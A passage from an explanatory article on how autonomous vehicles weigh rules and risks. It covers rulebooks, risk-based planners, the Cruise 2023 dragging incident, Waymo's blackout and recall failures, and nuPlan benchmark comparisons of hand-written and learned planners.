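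The same oversensitivity affects every rule near the top. Suppose driving round the double-parked van raises the chance of hitting somebody from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. Under a strict ranking, the car waits. It may wait as long as the van stays, because nothing has changed when the planner runs again. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that a car that drives at all has to accept some risk.

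Hard constraints can also leave a car stuck. A car that may never cross a solid line would stay stopped behind the van. Gerdes and Thornton simulated such a case and point out that the stopped car makes the obstacle longer for the drivers behind it. With softer constraints, their car could pass on the shoulder if the oncoming lane was too dangerous.

A ranking also depends on how the car classifies objects. Gerdes and Thornton propose three ranked rules: don't hit a pedestrian or cyclist, don't hit another vehicle, and don't hit anything else. This ranking has the advantage that the car only has to recognise what kind of object is in front of it, without predicting injuries. But if the perception system labels a crouching person as a bin, the rules will require the car to hit the person to avoid a parked car.

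Small changes in an estimate can have the same effect. If a planner acts on the most probable label, lowering the estimated probability that a shape is a pedestrian from 51% to 49% makes the planner treat it as an object, which can move the collision from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

In nuTonomy's experiment, a 10-centimetre error in the distance to a vehicle changes the expected impact speed by about 0.07 m/s. That would be enough to switch the choice between staying and swerving if the two impacts were nearly equal. A planner that replans several times a second could begin to swerve and then reverse the choice, using grip for steering that it needed for braking. Replacing the ranking with very large weights doesn't necessarily help. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when one penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt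 or rapidly changing commands.

### Thresholds, groups, harm and risk

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks deal with freezing by treating any risk below a threshold as zero. Geisslinger and colleagues also set a threshold, the *maximum acceptable risk*, but use it to sort trajectories into four levels of validity. The planner always chooses from the best level that contains a trajectory. If overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the threshold and staying behind them doesn't, the car stays behind. If no trajectory is valid, the planner ignores progress and comfort and minimises only risk, so it would have dropped the braking limit in nuTonomy's experiment if that limit were there for comfort.

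A threshold, like Halder's levels, is still sensitive to small errors at its edge, but it moves the sensitive point away from zero, where nearly every comparison between two manoeuvres would otherwise fall. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the threshold's value to "social consensus" and suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication.

Grouping rules by priority also helps, because weights within a group let the car accept a small loss on one rule for a large gain on another. The ranking between groups remains strict. Censi and colleagues expected a full rulebook for Singapore or Massachusetts to have about a dozen groups.

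Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car keeps slowing down even when a crash is certain.

Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from the sudden change in each party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, it is

m_B/(m_A + m_B) × (speed at which they come together)

where m_A and m_B are their masses. In nuTonomy's head-on crash, two equally heavy cars come together at 5.1 m/s, so each changes speed by about 2.6 m/s. If a 1,520-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5. A formula fitted to American crash records converts this change, together with the area of impact, into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people outside them. It ignores property damage, and also age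 and sex, in line with what ethics committees have asked for.

**Weighing the risk.** Risk, in this planner, is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. The planner adds up several measures of how a trajectory distributes risk, including the average over all road users, the differences between them, and the worst harm that could happen to anyone. Two invented trajectories show why the average alone isn't enough:

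| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Move towards oncoming traffic | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |

Passing close has the lower average risk, but it puts all the risk on the cyclist. If the difference in risk is given the same weight as the average, the total is 0.030 for passing close and 0.012 for moving over, so the car moves over.

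The fault discount is another term in the sum, and its printed formula has a slip. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users but don't divide the discount. With two road users, increasing the danger to anyone with a discount above one half would then lower the planner's cost. They say the planner must never seek to increase anyone's risk, so the discount needs the same division.

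They compared their planner with a selfish one, which considers only the ego vehicle's risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The highest risks recorded for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower with their planner, while those for the ego vehicle were similar. The harm in the crashes that occurred differed less between the planners, and for other road users it was about the same. There were few crashes. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so they left the fault discount out of the test, and it remains a proposal.

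A weighted sum can also switch between trajectories after a tiny change in an estimate, but it does so when their weighted totals are nearly equal and the choice matters little by the planner's measure. A strict ranking can switch between a good trajectory and one that is terrible on every lower rule. With a weighted sum, however, a large enough saving in time could outweigh a small risk to a person. Gerdes and Thornton therefore recommend combining strict rules against collisions with adjustable penalties for breaking traffic law and losing progress.

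Official ethics bodies tend to favour weighing risks. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the German ethics code for automated driving argues for "balancing risks", and a European Commission expert group treats dilemmas as the extreme case of ordinary risk management. Neither specifies how the risks should be weighted. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can switch between minimising risk to one road user and minimising risk to another, and notes that this choice is currently left mainly to the car's designer.

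### Cruise, October 2023: moving when the car should have stayed still

In each of the two best-documented failures on real roads, a car used a fallback manoeuvre that would have been sensible in a slightly different situation. Neither failure involved a choice between victims.

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, then hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started driving again with her trapped underneath.

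Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car pulled over after the collision. Its software was designed either to keep the car where it was after a collision or to move it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it moved the car. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision with a car in the next lane, because a stationary car in traffic may cause another crash.

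A second error made the manoeuvre pointless. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had not recognised that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from Exponent's report and one by a law firm:

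| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other driver hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes it begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops, after dragging her about 6 metres |

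According to the recall report, the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". By Koopman's timeline, it had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. As in nuTonomy's experiment, the collision was unavoidable only because of how the car braked.

The car had also lost track of the pedestrian. It braked because there was something in the road. Its lidar could hardly detect her so close to the bumper. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person's. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. It stopped early only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

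Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. Even a valid proof that the software followed its rule for side impacts would not have prevented the car from moving again. Fault-based ranking wouldn't have helped either, because the other driver caused the first impact but the Cruise car's own software made the car move again.

Cruise's recall covered the collision software in 950 driverless systems. The company said its software update would have kept the car stationary in this case. By the time of the recall report, it had installed the update only in its supervised test cars, and it promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to service. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The regulator said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging, which Cruise acknowledged in a later statement. Cruise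 paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension.

The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would find an error that rare, but at the weekly mileage of Waymo's present fleet, such an error would recur once every two and a half weeks to six months.

Koopman goes further than Cruise's update and recommends that after hitting something that may have been a person, the car should not move again without a remote operator's approval. That seems right for such a rare event, but routinely asking for approval in uncertain situations can go badly wrong, as Waymo found two years later.

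### Waymo, December 2025: waiting when the cars should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars.

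The cars generally recognised the dark signals correctly and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. They lacked the information that the whole district had lost power, which would have made each dark signal much easier to interpret. In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo (2026) says that confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

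Waiting a few seconds at one dark junction is cautious and nearly harmless, but long delays can build up when hundreds of cars use the same rule and share the same remote staff. If the staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a new request has to wait seven and a half minutes. No single car's planner could predict this delay from its own sensors.

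Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines such events. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates the effect of the confirmation rule.

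City records show that the stopped cars obstructed emergency services. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The backlog can't have caused every obstruction, because firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the burning substation soon after 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests.

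A planner like Halder's, which ranks making way for an ambulance above staying in lane, would have helped only if it also ranked making way above waiting for confirmation. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car did do what its designers intended, but the designers had written a fallback that relied on a prompt answer, and they could have foreseen that a citywide power cut could delay it.

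Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the missing context and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also triggers an alert, so staff can step in sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

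Both changes concern power cuts, and cars have since become stuck for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Knowing that a district has no electricity also doesn't help a car decide whether it can drive through a flood. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

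## What it costs to write driving behaviour by hand

Cruise's engineers wrote the rule that a car should pull over after a side impact, and Waymo's wrote the one that made cars wait for confirmation at traffic lights that were out. Both rules were sensible for the cases the engineers had in mind. A car that drives by written rules needs many such rules, which take hours to write and can still fail in cases their writers didn't foresee.

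### From fifteen rules to two hundred

nuTonomy's 15 or so production rules covered driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups, including rare cases such as "do not scare farm animals". Nobody seems to have tested that estimate by writing them all. The *ScenicRules* rulebook, published seven years later, has 19.

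Two hundred rules need not take much text, since Karimi and Duggirala's whole program for unsigned junctions took about 150 lines. But writing a rule down is only part of the work. For the rule about farm animals, the perception software has to recognise a cow and perhaps detect that it is about to bolt. Engineers have to decide how much worse it is to disturb a herd than a single hen, and whether either matters more than delaying the traffic behind. Then they need tests with animals in them. Censi and colleagues also include limits on speed set by the car's own computing power, and a preference for behaviour that looks natural to other people.

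### Fitting a new rule in among the old ones

Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Engineers can avoid most of those comparisons by sorting the 200 rules into 12 groups of about equal size and ranking the groups. They then only have to compare rules within each group, which leaves about 1,600 pairs. Even without groups, they could place a new rule in a complete ranking of 200 with about eight comparisons, because each comparison halves the number of places where the rule could go.

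Ranking a new rule takes little work, but finding out how it changes the car's driving takes a lot. A rule placed anywhere above the bottom of the list can reverse preferences that engineers have already checked, and two rules may be on the list for years before a situation arises in which they conflict.

Exceptions make the rules harder to write. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its signals on to stop until the bus moves, the signals go off or the bus driver waves the car on. The driver need not stop at all if the bus is on a separate roadway. A programmer also has to decide what the car should do if the bus driver waves it on while a child is still crossing, or if an ambulance comes up behind. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and although most will never matter, somebody has to justify leaving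 them out.

### Moving to another city or country

Even with a shared international rulebook, engineers would have to add local rules, such as those for passing school buses. Section 20 of Germany's StVO lets drivers pass a marked school bus that is standing at a stop with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace and with enough room to rule out any danger to passengers. The German rule limits speed and distance, while the Texan rule requires drivers to stay stopped until a condition is met, so engineers can't convert one into the other by changing parameters. The perception software also has to detect a folding stop arm in Texas and hazard lights in Germany.

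Driving habits vary from place to place, as laws do. Censi and colleagues joke about the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left the moment the light goes green, ahead of the oncoming traffic. A self-driving car in Boston has to expect this, though it doesn't have to do it itself. A safety proof that assumes oncoming drivers wait their turn doesn't apply there, so engineers have to redo it with a weaker assumption. The lowest-ranked rules also tend to depend on the particular vehicle and software, so a new car model can require changes even in the same city.

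### What caution costs

Weaker assumptions about other drivers usually make a self-driving car more cautious. Suppose the car is merging into a lane moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). With the values used earlier to illustrate Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, including guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², the safe following distance at that speed is 40.4 metres. The car needs that distance both in front and behind, plus 4.5 metres for its own length, so it needs a gap of about 85 metres.

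If 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane, their front bumpers are 48 metres apart on average. With random spacing, only about 15% of the gaps are long enough. If both the self-driving car and the one behind it can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the necessary gap shrinks to about 49 metres, and a third of the gaps are long enough. In a lane where everyone keeps exactly the required 40 metres, no gap is ever long enough.

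Human drivers merge from a slip road by signalling, edging over and trusting that somebody will let them in. A car following a worst-case rule can't rely on that, because the driver it would pull in front of might speed up instead. It then stops at the end of the slip road, where it blocks the drivers behind it and has to join fast traffic from a standstill. A learned planner can pick up from its data that people usually make room, but there is no guarantee that they will.

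This drawback comes more from assuming the worst case than from writing rules down. Engineers can write less cautious rules, as Hasuo's group did for pulling over, but these require more proof work and stronger assumptions.

### The Urban Challenge and the unforeseen

At the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, the teams mostly wrote their cars' behaviour by hand. Caltech's car, Alice, failed to qualify for the final. During a qualifying test of merging into traffic, it kept slowing and starting again in the middle of a junction. *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, 2009) explains the cause of the fault.

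The problem involved three pieces of software, each reasonable on its own. The planner could plan a sharp left turn. The steering controller limited how fast the wheel could turn at low speed, to protect the steering. A safety component slowed the car sharply if it strayed too far from its planned path. When Alice set off slowly into a sharp turn, it couldn't steer quickly enough to follow the path, so it strayed and the safety component slowed it down. At the lower speed it still couldn't make the turn, and the cycle repeated.

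More than 300 miles of test driving and thousands of hours of simulation had never produced this behaviour. Once the researchers knew where to look, formal analysis helped them work out which planned paths the controller could follow safely.

In the final, MIT's car and Cornell's car collided at low speed. Engineers from both teams investigated the collision together and, in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), blamed phantom obstacles, trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles, a failure to anticipate what the other car would do, and motion planning that put too much weight on lane constraints relative to the distance to the other vehicle. A better ranking of the planner's priorities would have addressed only the last of these problems.

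Perception has improved greatly since 2007, so the phantom obstacles are weak evidence about today's cars. Alice's fault remains more relevant, because Waymo found a similar conflict between sensible features in 2025.

### A rule about school buses meets a rule about not being in the way

Waymo's recalls show how hard it can be to carry out a rule that takes one sentence to state. They don't establish how well hand-written rules work in general, because Waymo's software combines learned and engineered parts.

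In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and set off again to get out of the way.

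The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An engineer who looked only for recent changes to the school-bus behaviour could easily have missed the cause.

The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October, around the time that media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By 17 November, every affected car had new software that no longer prioritised clearing the road over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

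The school bus violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Federal accident investigators at the NTSB are also investigating two of the incidents, both in Austin in January 2026, and have not yet determined the cause.

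The later incidents don't prove that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong, since a car can fail to stay behind a bus for more than one reason. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (quoted in St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

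### Closed lanes and police officers

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones, though driving into roadworks would seem just as easy to forbid. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The June filing covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the problem to giving the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

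These causes need different repairs. Engineers can fix a wrong priority by changing the order, but no order helps if the software hasn't recognised the roadworks. Waymo changed both the priorities and the recognition, and made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. It also improved how it finds planned roadworks in advance and enabled remote staff to help more.

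Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Its November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). We can't tell whether the June update made such events rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

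The second November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Any rule for this situation has to cover the time when the officer is out of sight. Two formulas that look like the same instruction treat it differently:

```
G( officer_signals_stop → car_stationary )
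G( officer_signals_stop → ( car_stationary U officer_signals_go ) )
```

The first formula lets the car move as soon as it can no longer see the signal. The second makes it wait until the officer waves it on, so it waits forever if the officer finishes work and walks away. A usable rule needs some way to judge whether an officer the car can't see has gone for good.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan adds that the person waving may not be a police officer, or may direct the car onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive. Hogan also describes rolling roadblocks, in which a Californian patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to drive past one. Hogan didn't know what a rolling roadblock was on first meeting one either, but slowed down and stayed behind. Engineers can write a rule for roadblocks now that they have seen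 the problem, but they can't write one for an improvised instruction they haven't foreseen.

### Are written rules easier to explain and repair?

Parker promised that formal logic would make it easy for nuTonomy to find out what its car had done wrong. The first school-bus recall partly supports this. Waymo could name the feature that made its cars move, explain in a sentence why it did so, and say what should have taken priority. It had repaired every car eight weeks after the first known event. That speed would be hard to match if the behaviour were spread across millions of numbers in a trained model, with no separate feature to identify as the cause.

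But a readable rule explains only what the software did with the information it had. The "and/or" in the construction-zone filing leaves unclear how much priorities and recognition were each to blame. Cruise's rule was known exactly, but it took an outside investigation of the sensor data to explain why the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact.

Repairing a fault is harder than explaining it. Waymo's repair put one existing behaviour ahead of another, and that kind of change can reverse decisions in other situations. For example, if a fire engine is stuck behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, the new priority, read literally, keeps the car where it is. That may well be right when children are crossing, but somebody has to decide it and test it.

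Hu's complaint that debugging gets harder as rules are added doesn't really contradict Parker's promise, which was about a system with about 15 rules. A person can read 15 rules and work out which one decided a manoeuvre, but reading 200 won't reveal every situation in which two of them apply at once.

### What learned planners cost instead

Learned planners shift much of this work from writing rules to collecting and checking examples, and the most important examples are rare. *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's dataset of difficult situations, has about 12 hours of driving in situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. At that rate, engineers would have to search at least 40,000 hours of recordings to find those 12 hours. A planner trained to imitate people will also learn to pass stopped school buses if enough drivers in its data do so, unless somebody removes those examples.

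Repairs to a trained network are also less precise, because it contains no written rule about school buses that engineers can edit. Instead, they add examples or change the reward, retrain, and check that the car hasn't become worse at something unrelated. Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) summed up the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Engineers therefore need *regression tests*, which repeat old scenarios after every change to check that what used to work still does.

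The first school-bus recall supports both sides of the argument. A written priority was wrong, but it did no visible harm until a new prediction method changed the information it received. It is unclear from the filing whether that method was learned. In a mixed system, engineers who change either the rules or the models have to retest the other.

### Learning the numbers and the ranking

Some researchers try to save labour by keeping the written rules and learning the details. Censi and colleagues suggest learning parameters such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that a car adapts to local driving habits, as well as learning some of the lower-ranked rules and some of the priorities from observed behaviour. They argue that if the safety rules stay fixed at the top of the ranking, the car can adapt "without ever compromising safety", even if someone tampers with the data.

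That holds within the ranking, but it is too strong on the road, where clearance is also a margin for error. If a car learns to pass parked vehicles at 10 centimetres, its plan doesn't break the rule against collisions, but an 11-centimetre error in perception is enough to cause one. Local driving habits can also be unsafe to learn from. In the German motorway recordings, 37% of vehicles failed the safe-distance formula, so a following distance fitted to them would be shorter than the rule allows.

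*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn driving preferences while limiting what the data can change. People compare pairs of drives, and the program looks for weights on the parts of a signal temporal logic formula that give the preferred drives higher scores. The weights change how much each part counts but not whether a drive satisfies the formula, so a drive that breaks it never scores above one that satisfies it. In a pilot study with simulated scenes at a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods and did better where safety was concerned. Somebody still has to write the formula, and the method helps least when every option breaks a rule, because it only guarantees that drives that break the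 formula won't score above drives that satisfy it.

Learning a whole ranking would take a lot of judgements. *The Reasonable Crowd* collected about 24 votes on each pair of drives. At that rate, testing one scene for each of the 19,900 pairs in a 200-rule rulebook would need nearly 480,000 votes. *ScenicRules* suggests that people's priorities also vary with the scene, so one scene per pair may not be enough. A company could skip the many pairs that will hardly ever conflict, but it could easily skip one that matters, such as the conflict between staying behind a school bus and getting out of its way.

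## Written rules and learned planners compared in tests

Few companies would pay engineers to write driving rules by hand if learned planners clearly drove better. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly on nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator built largely at Motional. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. nuPlan's developers meant it to encourage learned planners, but a mostly hand-written planner won its first competition.

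In this research, "rule-based" only means that people wrote the decision-making by hand. These planners have no safety proofs like the one for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and most add up weighted scores instead of ranking their rules strictly.

### Copying a driver and driving a car

In an *open-loop test*, the simulator replays a recorded drive and scores the planner on how closely its proposed trajectories match what the human driver did. The proposals never affect the car's motion. Suppose the driver waited four seconds behind the double-parked van before going round it. A planner that goes round at once, with the oncoming lane empty, scores poorly even though the manoeuvre is sensible. The test also gives a good score to a planner that drifts slightly towards the kerb, because the simulator keeps returning the car to the human's path before the drift adds up.

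In a *closed-loop test*, simulated control software carries out the planner's trajectory, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. nuPlan's closed-loop tests last 15 seconds and use either *replayed* or *reactive* traffic. In replayed traffic, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if the self-driving car is in their way. In reactive traffic, other vehicles adjust their speed to whatever is in front of them, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

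The closed-loop score starts as a weighted average of four parts: time to collision (weight 5), progress along the human's route (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). A car with a progress score of 0.8, no comfort points and full marks for the rest gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or about 81 out of 100. Serious failures, such as causing a crash with another vehicle or leaving the road, reduce the whole score to zero. Some versions include points for matching the recorded trajectory, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), so closed-loop scoring can still favour imitation.

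The two kinds of test can give opposite results. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, PDM-Open, that received only the centreline of the lane and the ego vehicle's recent movement. It had no information about other road users, so it couldn't have detected the van. It still got the best open-loop score of any planner they tested, 86 out of 100. In closed loop, its small errors accumulated until, in one example, it drove off the road.

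Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar effect when they changed the inputs of a larger network. With the car's past movements as an input, the network scored 90 in open loop and 61 in closed loop. With only the car's present position and heading, it scored 81 in open loop and 86 in closed loop. They suspect that the first version learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, which matches a recording well but leads to poor driving.

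### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

The hand-written planner that did best in 2023 was PDM-Closed, also by Dauner and colleagues. It extends the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a car-following formula from 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, s\* the desired gap and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how gradually acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, a desired gap of 10 metres, a = 1 m/s² and δ = 4. With a gap of 20 metres, it accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 10 metres it slows at 0.2 m/s², and at 5 metres it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

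IDM alone follows one centreline at one target speed. PDM-Closed tries several options at each step:

1. It takes the centreline of the lanes along its route, which it finds by searching the map.
2. It predicts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, a metre to the left and a metre to the right.
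4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds.
5. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
6. If even the best proposal leads to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

All this takes about 0.09 seconds. Removing the prediction step lowered the score most, from 92 to 86 in reactive traffic. The score fell to 88 when the planner used a single target speed and to 89 when it stayed on the centreline.

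PDM-Closed can pass the double-parked van if moving over by a metre is enough. Otherwise it waits, because it can't change lanes.

### The 2023 result

Dauner and colleagues compared the planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary driving scenarios.

| Planner | Decision-making | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
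| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | hand-written | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Most of the learned planners scored between 50 and 59 in closed loop, far below PDM-Closed. The best learned planner, PlanCNN, did slightly worse than plain IDM. In open loop, the learned planners scored higher than the rule-based ones.

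The competition averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, so Dauner and colleagues entered a hybrid that added a neural network to PDM-Closed. The network changed only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting how the car drove, because nuPlan's control software uses only the first two seconds. When they let the network adjust the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score dropped from 92 to 58.

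### Did the test favour rules?

nuPlan's reactive vehicles also follow IDM, and Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. It can't be the main reason for PDM-Closed's lead, though, because PDM-Closed did just as well in replayed traffic.

PDM-Closed also had an advantage in scoring because its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's. The hand-written planners in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) use their own cost functions, and the best scored 90.0 in replayed traffic, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. Copying the metric therefore seems to add a few points at most. But Look tuned the planners on 84 training scenarios against nuPlan's official score, so they weren't independent of it either.

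Every planner received a detailed map and accurate positions for the objects around it, which real sensors can't always provide. This probably helps rule-based planners more, because a hand-written collision check relies directly on those positions. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions, the score of Urban Driver, a learned planner, fell only from 67 to 64. They didn't report the same test for the rule-based IDM, so we can't tell from this which kind of planner is less affected by such errors.

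The strongest objection in 2023 concerned difficult driving. Cheng and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it did worst. On this set, Test14-hard, PDM-Closed scored 65 in replayed traffic, while their learned planner, PlanTF, scored 73. In reactive traffic PDM-Closed still led, with 75 against about 62. Its low score in replayed traffic is unsurprising because the scenarios were chosen for its poor performance, so Test14-hard is better evidence of PDM-Closed's particular weaknesses than of the weaknesses of rules in general.

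### Replacing the simulated traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with traffic from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic trajectories step by step. The model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, chosen by their distance, relative speed and heading, while the rest follow the recording. IDM vehicles stay in the middle of their lanes and respond only to what is in front of them. The diffusion model's vehicles can also move aside, change lanes and give way at junctions.

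On an ordinary set of scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell only from 91.6 to 90.6. It stayed ahead of the best learned planner, Diffusion Planner, whose score rose from 83.2 to 88.5. The ranking changed on Test14-hard. The table also includes the scores for replayed traffic reported by Cheng and colleagues and by Look.

| Planner | Hard cases, IDM traffic | Hard cases, nuPlan-R | Hard cases, replayed traffic |
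|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

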